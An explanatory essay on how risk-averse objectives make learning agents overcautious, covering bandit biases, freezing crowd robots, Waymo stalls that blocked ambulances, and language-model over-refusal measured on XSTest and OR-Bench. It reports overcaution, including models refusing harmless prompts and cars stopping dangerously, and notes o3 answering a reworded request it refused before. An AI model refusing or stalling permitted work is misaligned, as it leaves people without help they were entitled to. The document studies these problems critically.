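Learners that use Bayes' rule avoid this bias on average because they take sample size into account. If they start from a correct prior, their beliefs average out to the prior mean, since a rational learner can't expect new evidence to move its belief in a known direction. But most still finish below that mean. Denrell kept the same sampling rule and drew each option's true mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When the payoff noise also had a variance of 1, 53.4% of learners finished with a negative belief. With a noise variance of 5, 57.7% did. The beliefs still average 0 because the pessimists have seen fewer samples, so their beliefs are milder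 than the optimists'.

An observer could easily mistake these learners for risk-averse, though none of them dislikes risk. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell shows that even a risk-neutral learner that learns optimally may come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same expected value and a symmetric distribution.

The effect can reverse when the uncertain option has rare, large losses. Suppose the delivery robot crashed on one trip in eleven, so that driving was worth 0 on average. After five trips, 62% of robots would have had no crash, and all of those would overrate driving. With the usual crash rate of 1%, most robots have a long run of successes and keep driving. But a crash on any of the first ten trips pushes the running total below zero. Nearly 10% of robots have such a crash, and if they then quit for good, each gives up an average of 8.9 per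 trip.

### Familiar options keep an advantage

The learners described so far treat a poorly known option like any other. Economists also study agents with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds as distinct from known risks. The distinction seems to matter for exploration. Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, found that people's attitudes to ambiguity, but not to risk, predicted how they behaved in a game where they chose between exploring and exploiting what they knew.

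Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, study where cautious agents settle in the long run. A choice is self-confirming if it is the best one given the agent's beliefs and produces no evidence against them. A robot that stays in the depot because it believes the road is terrible has made a self-confirming choice.

In one variant of the main example, a player can take 1.25 for certain or guess which side of a coin an opponent has picked. The guessing game has a low-stakes version, which pays 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, and a high-stakes version, which pays 4 or 0. Opponents pick each side half the time, so guessing pays an average of 1.5 in the low-stakes version and 2 in the high-stakes version.

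A player who is neutral about ambiguity will settle on the high-stakes game, because at least one of the two guesses looks worth 2 or more whatever the player believes about the opponents. A moderately ambiguity-averse player can settle permanently on the low-stakes game after learning the odds there but not in the high-stakes game. An extremely averse player, who assumes the worst about anything untested, can keep taking the 1.25 forever.

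Battigalli and colleagues prove that greater ambiguity aversion never removes a self-confirming outcome and can add new ones. An agent that has made the same choice for a long time knows the odds, so ambiguity aversion no longer affects how it values that choice. But a more ambiguity-averse agent places a lower value on every untested option. The researchers describe this as a kind of status quo bias. The bias is towards the familiar, so it could equally keep a robot on a dangerous road that it knows well.

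Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study how agents get into these traps. Their running example is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in an unknown mix. A gambler bets on a colour each round and wins 1 if it comes up. The gambler thinks three mixes are equally likely: no yellow balls, one-third yellow or two-thirds yellow. They value a bet as

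$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda R(\theta)}$$

where μ(θ) is the probability that mix θ is the true one, and R(θ) is the bet's expected payoff if it is. This is the entropic formula with λ in place of β, but here it penalises uncertainty about the odds rather than bad luck.

Black and yellow both win a third of the time on average, but the gambler can learn something only by betting on yellow. One plan is to always bet on black. Another is to try yellow once and, if it wins, keep betting on it, or if it loses, switch to black for good. With a discount factor of 0.39, trying yellow is the better plan at λ = 1, but always betting on black is better at λ = 2. A more patient gambler has more reason to try yellow, because later wins count for more. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying yellow remains better until λ reaches about 13.5.

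If the urn is really two-thirds yellow, a gambler who tries yellow has a one-in-three chance of losing and getting stuck on black, while one who never tries it is certain to stay stuck. So an agent can get stuck without ambiguity aversion, but ambiguity aversion makes it more likely. For problems where only one option has unknown odds, Battigalli and colleagues prove that an ambiguity-averse agent never experiments for longer than a neutral agent with the same starting beliefs. Whenever the averse agent ends up with the best option, the neutral agent does too.

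The agent can learn here only by taking the bet that it dislikes. It has more reason than an ambiguity-neutral agent to get rid of uncertainty, and Battigalli and colleagues agree that it would typically pay more for information if someone sold it separately. They cite experiments by Anderson (2012) on bandit problems, in which people choose repeatedly between options like slot machines with unknown payouts. Participants experimented less than ambiguity-neutral agents would have if they valued information as highly.

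### What makes the mistake permanent?

Lock-in lasts only if the familiar choice reveals nothing about the alternative. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of a seller who is sure that 90% of customers would pay a low price, but doesn't know whether 80% or none of them would pay a high one. At the low price, 90% buy in either case, so the seller can't learn the answer from its sales. If the seller could see what each customer was willing to pay, it would learn the answer without raising the price. More generally, Battigalli and colleagues show that an agent whose feedback doesn't depend on its choices will settle on the best option, as long as its beliefs don't rule out the truth.

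An idle robot could see the payoffs it missed by watching other robots drive. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that learners take more risks when they get this kind of feedback. Mahajan and Seymour add that watching others make mistakes is far safer than making them oneself.

For the mistake to go unnoticed, the world also has to stay the same. In the models of Battigalli and colleagues, the odds are fixed and the familiar option keeps performing as expected. If the depot started to flood, a robot that had ruled out the road might have to use it, and would then discover its mistake.

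Finally, the error persists only if the agent stops exploring. Denrell's bias fades as samples accumulate, so a learner that keeps sampling even occasionally will eventually correct its estimate. But an agent may stop even if it cares about the future. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, the agent gives later rewards less weight, so it can reasonably decide that another experiment isn't worthwhile. After that, it gets no new evidence that could correct the error.

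### Cautious learners need more evidence

An agent that is willing to explore may still need far more evidence if its objective is very risk-averse. Suppose the delivery robot must be 95% confident that going has a positive value before it starts regular deliveries. Under CVaR at level α, going has a positive value if the crash probability is below α/11. To establish this, the robot needs about 330 crash-free test drives at α = 0.1, and about 3,300 at α = 0.01.

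Under entropic risk, the robot needs many more crash-free test drives: about 1,100 at β = 0.05, 104,000 at β = 0.1 and 1.7 billion at β = 0.2. In 2020, Yingjie Fei and co-authors proved more generally that worst-case regret under entropic risk must grow exponentially with β and with the length of each run. Regret is the total value an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start.

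A strict safety limit takes a lot of data to verify when the agent's policy comes close to the limit. If a robot's true crash rate is 1% and the limit is 2%, a typical record of about 270 trips is enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot complies. If the limit is 1.1%, the margin is ten times smaller, so the robot needs a hundred times as many trips, about 27,000, and will crash about 270 times along the way. If the limit is 0, no number of trips can prove compliance.

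Better exploration can reduce these problems. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) show in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* that an agent can learn CVaR policies faster by deliberately overrating actions it has rarely tried. But they say their approach suits settings where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

### When curiosity is fatal

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment a computer could simulate. This standard is fairly weak, since an agent that falls into a hole it can't escape can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the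 hole.

Even so, they prove that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is "incapacitated" if it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent would be a great loss of ability. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.

Suppose a robot has driven off a bridge a few times and then stops. It can't rule out a world that matches everything it has seen, but in which driving off the bridge once more would bring maximal reward forever. Asymptotic optimality requires the robot to do well in that world too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every attempt. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as n grows.

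One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life.

An agent can have good reason to stop exploring even if it is risk-neutral. In another of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if it tries at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the date is still to come is only 1 in 103, and another try isn't worth giving up the 0.5. If the date turned out to be step 101, the agent would be wrong forever, but its decision to stop would still have been reasonable.

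The theorem is a good reason not to require an agent to test everything eventually, but it doesn't justify every refusal to explore. It applies to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance, and it doesn't establish how soon a disaster will happen. For example, a robot whose designers tell it never to drive off bridges can still test a new footpath.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the agent could recover from a failure. Suppose a robot earns the same amount each day and can spend a day testing a new route. There is a 2% chance that the route would raise its earnings by half, so the test adds about 1% to its expected future earnings. If the test might destroy the robot, it is worthwhile only if the chance of destruction is below about 1%. Planning further ahead doesn't change this limit, because a longer future increases the loss from destruction and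 the value of the discovery in the same proportion. But if the worst that can happen is a lost day, a robot with more than a hundred days of work ahead of it should run the test even if it is certain to lose the day.

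## Is doing nothing safe for robots and driverless cars?

The case for keeping the delivery robot in its depot often depends on assigning a return of 0 to staying. That value is right only if stopping is safe, which means the surroundings must tolerate an agent that isn't moving, and stopping must remain safe as the task goes on. A robot parked in a dry depot meets both conditions, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit by drivers who can't brake in time. A surgical robot can safely refuse to begin an operation, but stopping after it has cut into an artery leaves the patient bleeding.

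Suppose a robot's operation goes smoothly 90% of the time, for a return of +10. The other 10% of the time, something goes wrong halfway, and the robot can either finish anyway, for a return of −50, or stop, for a return of −200. If its designers score every stop as 0, the robot will start operations and stop whenever something goes wrong. It values this plan at 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the plan loses 11 on average. Starting and always finishing would return +4 on average. The wrong value for stopping makes the robot too cautious during an operation. If the robot couldn't finish after something went wrong, the same error would make it start operations when it shouldn't.

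The delivery robot's depot may be dangerous too. If it floods one day in fifty, as in the earlier example, staying has a 2% chance of the −100 loss, compared with 1% for going.

| Measure | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −2 | +8.9 |
| CVaR at level 0.10 | −20 | −1 |
| Entropic risk at β = 0.05 | −27.5 | −14.7 |
| Worst outcome | −100 | −100 |

Staying is now the riskier choice, and no amount of extra risk aversion can make it the better one. Going has a smaller chance of disaster and a better result when there is no disaster, so at most the two options tie, as they do under maximin. Even a much safer depot would change the robot's decision. Under CVaR at level 0.10, going is better whenever staying has more than a 0.1% chance of the loss, which is a tenth of the risk on the road. A designer who rounds a 0.2% risk down to zero will therefore get a robot that stays when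 its own objective favours going. (Sunstein's complaint about the precautionary principle was similar, since a regulator who blocks an activity can also cause harm.)

### Measuring side effects against inaction

Safety researchers also use inaction as a baseline for measuring an agent's side effects. A designer who wants a robot to deliver parcels without disturbing anything else can subtract a penalty for the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state:

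$$R(s_t, a_t) - \mu \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here d measures the difference, μ sets the size of the penalty, and $b_t$ is the baseline state at time t. In the SafeLife experiments, the baseline was the starting state, so the agents received penalties for patterns that grew on their own. The obvious fix is to use the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had never acted. The patterns then grow in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to destroy them.

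But this baseline can count the benefits of a task as side effects. Suppose the delivery robot brings insulin to a patient who would otherwise die. The patient is dead in the baseline, so the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the insulin back. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind call this problem offsetting. One solution is to reset the baseline at every step and compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the robot has delivered the insulin, doing nothing leaves the patient alive, so taking the insulin back would no longer reduce the penalty.

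Resetting the baseline fails when stopping is dangerous. For a car on a bend, doing nothing means not turning the wheel, so the car leaves the road. If the penalty covers every kind of change, steering round the bend counts as a large side effect because it prevents a crash. If the penalty covers only damage beyond the baseline, the car can scrape a parked van without penalty, since the crash would have been worse. A better baseline would be a competent default, such as keeping to the lane or pulling over, though someone would have to design it.

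### Robots that freeze in crowds

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described a well-known case of robotic paralysis in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), which they named the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each pedestrian might walk and looks for a path that avoids all those places. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy. In a dense enough crowd, these areas cover every route, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

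A single pedestrian can be enough to stop a robot. Suppose someone is walking towards it down the middle of a corridor 3.5 metres wide, and its estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Its prediction of their sideways position three seconds ahead then has a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, so a range of two standard deviations on either side is 3.6 metres wide. If the robot has to avoid that whole range, it can't get past, although two people could easily pass each other there.

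More accurate predictions of each individual would help in the corridor, but they don't solve the problem in a dense crowd. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. Five people are coming towards it side by side, with gaps of 0.6 metres between them, and it needs 1.1 metres to get through. Based on those predictions, every gap is too narrow. But the two people nearest the robot would probably each step aside by 25 centimetres, as they would for another pedestrian, which would make enough room. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) calls this joint collision avoidance, and a model that predicts each person separately leaves it out.

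Trautman and Krause instead predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's. As *Safe mobility support system using crowd mapping and avoidance route planning* (2026) explains, their model captures how the paths of people and robots depend on each other. It starts with a range of likely paths for each of them and then reweights the combinations:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z)$$

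Here $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_i$ is the path of person i, and z is everything the robot has observed so far. The factor ψ is close to 0 if any two paths come too close at the same moment, and close to 1 if they all stay well apart. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path from that combination.

If each person's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, a 25-centimetre sidestep is about 0.71 times as probable as walking straight on. The combination in which both people step aside therefore keeps about half its weight, while the one in which the robot walks into them keeps almost none. The robot's likely paths lead towards its goal, so standing still for a long time is improbable too. As a result, in the best combination the two people move apart and the robot goes between them.

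Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs with a real robot in a busy cafeteria, and published the results in 2015. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the best version of their model did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation assumed less about other people, but it behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

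The model's weakness is that people might not make room. An older method, ORCA, assumes that everyone does their share to avoid collisions. According to *TASC* (2026), real pedestrians don't reliably do this, and ORCA fails when they don't. Someone looking at a phone may not step aside, so the robot has to treat cooperation as likely rather than certain and keep checking for it.

Later researchers have tried other remedies. In *Frozone* (2020), the robot predicts the zones where it would get stuck or be in people's way, and steers around them early. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot join a group of pedestrians who are going its way. One part of the program, trained by reinforcement learning, picks a point to follow, and another plans short, safe movements towards it. The robot froze less often than it did with the comparison methods,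 and it worked without retraining in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

The results of *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) show how a robot can avoid every collision and still be too hesitant. Its planner samples many possible paths, gives each a cost S, and averages them with weights proportional to

$$e^{-S/\tau}$$

where τ controls how strongly the planner favours cheap paths. The cost includes a field around each person that extends in the direction they are predicted to walk. The robot had no collisions in 300 simulated trials, while the standard planner had more and more as the crowd grew denser. But the robot took longer routes, and in dense crowds the fields filled most of the space, so it tended to wait for people to clear. If waiting costs 3 and every route through the crowd costs 8, then at τ = 1 waiting gets about 148 times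 as much weight as any one of those routes.

The paper distinguishes this from classical freezing, which it attributes to there currently being no collision-free path. The two seem more alike than that, since Trautman and Krause's robot also stopped because it predicted collisions that might never happen, even if the way ahead was clear for now.

It is hard to tell how well any of these methods would work in a new crowd. *HiCrowd* used two kinds of simulation. One replayed recordings of real pedestrians, who couldn't make room for the robot. In the other, simulated people reacted to the robot, so the result depends on how readily the programmers made them give way. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations don't report controlled crowd densities or test the robot at densities beyond those it was developed for.

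A robot that stops can also be a nuisance, because it leaves the people around it to work out what to do. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of a cleaning robot that stopped in front of an airport gate as passengers arrived. People couldn't tell whether it was giving way or about to move. Just as they began to walk around it, it started again, and a mother and child had to hurry to get past.

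### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

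This worked for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission, requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

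The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Many cars stopped more than once, so accounts that give about 1,500 as the number of stalled cars are too high. Waymo says the count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four signals for each stop. Waymo declined to tell city officials how long its cars had blocked traffic, but at two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours.

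At least three badly placed cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

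At the same hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose they can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, the cars hardly have to wait. If 110 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits about three minutes behind 300 others. A power cut makes hundreds of cars ask at once, so a null action that is safe for one agent, such as asking for help and waiting at a broken signal, can be dangerous when a whole fleet takes it.

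Waymo seems to have concluded that the rule was over-cautious. The company wrote that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there need to send fewer requests.

Outside experts thought Waymo should have anticipated the problem. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the event was rare. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

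In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo had published its own explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the cars may have lost contact with the remote assistants, or may have rejected everything the assistants recommended. Rejecting every recommendation would have been paralysis in the strict sense. Smith also suggests that the companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests could turn a staff shortage into spiralling delays. This explanation fits best with Waymo's later account of a backlog. He adds that some cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so answering requests in the wrong order might not have cleared the jam.

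The public evidence doesn't show whether a risk-averse training objective contributed to the stalls. Waymo describes a rule for asking and waiting, and a car trained to maximise expected return would also have stopped under that rule. It is also hard to find out how much the cars depend on remote staff. Senator Edward Markey told the federal regulator that he had asked seven driverless car companies how often their remote staff intervene, and that they had refused to disclose it (Markey, 2026).

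### Blocked ambulances and stalled fleets

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, at first seemed relaxed about cars that stop for no reason. At its forum on driverless cars, it listed "stopping in-lane for no apparent reason" among behaviours that were merely odd and annoying. It took a harder line on emergencies in a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, which described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others had driven into emergency scenes. The agency called this a danger to the public, told companies to fix it immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

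The letter called for action but did not set a new rule, and California continued to let Waymo expand. State officials asked the company in May how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, and approved its updated safety plan in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks. Huneycutt (2026) replied for the state in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that the cars' ability to drive safely was a matter for another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles.

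Cars kept stalling after the power cut. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that first responders told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding", and cars were often freezing on active roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to more cities, its cars also keep meeting unexpected situations they have no script for.

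The problem has affected more than one company. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars. China then suspended new licences for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The cars stopped as a safety measure, but this left people stranded in places where stopping was dangerous.

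### Too timid in one place, too bold in another

Waymo's overall crash record is good. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) summarises a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles without a human driver, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. These figures are a strong reason not to judge the cars by a few incidents, since an occasional traffic jam may be acceptable if replacing a cautious car with a human driver would cause many more serious injuries. But crash statistics don't count patients waiting for delayed ambulances. They also don't show how much of the safety benefit comes from stopping when unsure, so the cars might be just as safe with fewer pointless stops.

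Several recalls in 2026 involved cars that were not cautious enough. In May, Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall covered cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six such incidents in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco.

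NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the construction zone incidents partly to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In a sense, the cars took too little care around construction zones because they were too cautious about other dangers. Simply raising the penalty for collisions might make this worse if the software put too little weight on a row of cones compared with nearby traffic.

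In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a closed construction area and another had tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they didn't always stay stopped for police hand signals.

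Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such cases are hard because driving is social as well as rule-based. Most drivers who see a police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on will stay behind it, even if nobody has taught them what the weaving means. The robot in the crowd had a similar difficulty because it didn't account for how people would respond to it. The cars needed to recognise which situation they were in, because more caution in general might have kept them behind the police but would also have left more of them waiting at dark signals.

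### Designing a safe place to stop

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't complete its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over, but at level 4 the car has to reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

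Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard for what counts as a safe enough stop. Without one, a company could count almost any stop as safe. He would classify a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate.

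The best place to stop depends partly on how long the car will be there. Suppose a car stopped in a traffic lane has a chance h of being hit in each minute, while driving to a side street carries a one-off crash risk of m. For small risks and crashes of equal severity, moving is safer if the car expects to wait for T minutes and

$$hT > m$$

If h is 0.05% and m is 0.1%, the car should stay if the wait is under two minutes and move if it is longer. A rule that works when remote staff answer in ten seconds can therefore be unsafe when they take ten minutes. If the car is blocking an ambulance, staying does more harm, so the car should move even for some shorter waits.

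The car must also always have a safe way to stop. Before each manoeuvre, its planner can check that it would still have one if a sensor failed or another driver did something unexpected. For example, the car shouldn't enter a junction unless it has room to leave on the other side. Engineers add backup brakes, steering and power so that the car can still stop safely when something breaks. The stop shouldn't be too sudden, either. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a target of no more than 4 metres per second squared for braking in such a stop, and requires hazard lights. At that rate, stopping from 60 kilometres per hour takes about four seconds and 35 metres.

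Finally, someone has to plan for many cars stopping at once. Smith and his fellow law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads. Asking a person for help is a reasonable fallback only if the car can do something safe when nobody answers. If a traffic light is out, the car could wait for a fixed time, then cross as at a four-way stop if the junction is clear, or pull over if it isn't.

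## Do language models trained to avoid harm become over-cautious?

A language model's null action is to refuse. Refusing can leave people at risk, even though it looks safer than stopping a car in the road, where it could block an ambulance. Someone who asks which painkillers are dangerous together and gets only an apology still doesn't know which combinations to avoid. Researchers call refusing a harmless request over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that blocks all harmful requests by rejecting every request, and is therefore useless.

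### How training can favour a refusal

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, describe a version called Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm separately. It maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm, which in practice means maximising

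$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]$$

where x is the user's prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the helpfulness reward, c is the harm cost and λ is the multiplier. (The full objective also has a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.)

Suppose a refusal is worth 0 and an answer is worth 1, minus a penalty of λ if it is harmful. If an answer has a probability p of being harmful, its expected value is 1 − λp, so the model should refuse when p is above 1/λ. Raising λ from 5 to 50 lowers this threshold from 20% to 2%.

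Now suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example because the question contains the word "kill", and the phrase "kill a python" sounds like cruelty to a snake. If the harm model puts the risk at 3% because of the wording, the language model answers at λ = 5 and refuses at λ = 50. A better harm model might put the risk at 0.01%, and the language model would then answer in both cases. Developers can therefore reduce over-refusal by lowering the multiplier, which lets more harmful answers through, or by getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. (If the multiplier adjusts itself during training, it can also overshoot, as in the delivery robot's case.)

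The value of 0 for refusing is as questionable here as it was for staying in the depot. If the person asking about painkillers has just taken both, the right value for refusing might be −2, and the model should then answer at up to three times the risk. Developers can easily miss this harm because many safety tests don't measure it. Toxicity benchmarks such as ToxiGen and HarmBench score harmful answers but don't count refusals of harmless requests (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*), so a model that refused everything would do very well on them.

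### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal by comparing how a model responds to harmless prompts that look dangerous and to prompts that are dangerous. The XSTest benchmark pairs safe and unsafe prompts with the same structure, so a model that responds to structure alone will get one of each pair wrong. OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions, along with a set of toxic prompts.

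Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on these two benchmarks, on ToxiGen, and on BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts about demographic groups. Other language models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. On OR-Bench, the results for five of the models were:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
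|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Most of the 21 models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are not a guide to current systems, but they are useful for understanding the trade-off. The two rates were almost unrelated across the models (r = −0.032). Changing the multiplier for a single model would still trade one error for the other, but comparing different models can hide this trade-off because some are better than others at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Qwen beat Llama on both measures, so at least some of Llama's refusals were over-cautious by almost any standard.

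Falcon is harder to judge. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 8.67 percentage points higher than Qwen's, and its rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts was 0.16 points lower. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, Falcon would make about 54 extra false refusals for each unsafe answer prevented. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the number would be about 54,000. Whether Falcon is over-cautious depends on how bad the unsafe answers are.

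The refusals suggest that the models were responding to surface features of the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone create a debate website focused on free speech. It also refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying that a response might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Several models protected disabled people much less well than racial and religious groups, so the extra caution wasn't being applied where it was most needed.

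*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal* reviews two explanations for this behaviour. Some researchers think models fixate on keywords. Others think the prompts are ambiguous without more context, in which case some of the refusals would be justified. The measurements also have a weakness, since Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judge models agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were harmful.

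### Rewarding safe partial answers

Relying on surface features can also make a model too permissive. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 to base refusals mainly on the user's apparent intent, so rewording the request was enough to change the response.

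For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that judges the answer instead. The training program gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer earns 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because its helpfulness, h, is low. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question has h = 1 and a safety score, s, of 0.3, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview that leaves out the dangerous details has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The overview earns the most, at 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the full answer and 0.1 for the refusal. If even an overview would be unsafe, the model can still earn something by explaining why it won't help and suggesting an alternative.

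To isolate the effect of the new reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with the new method. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, compared how the two models answered prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous, the two models were about equally safe, but the new model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

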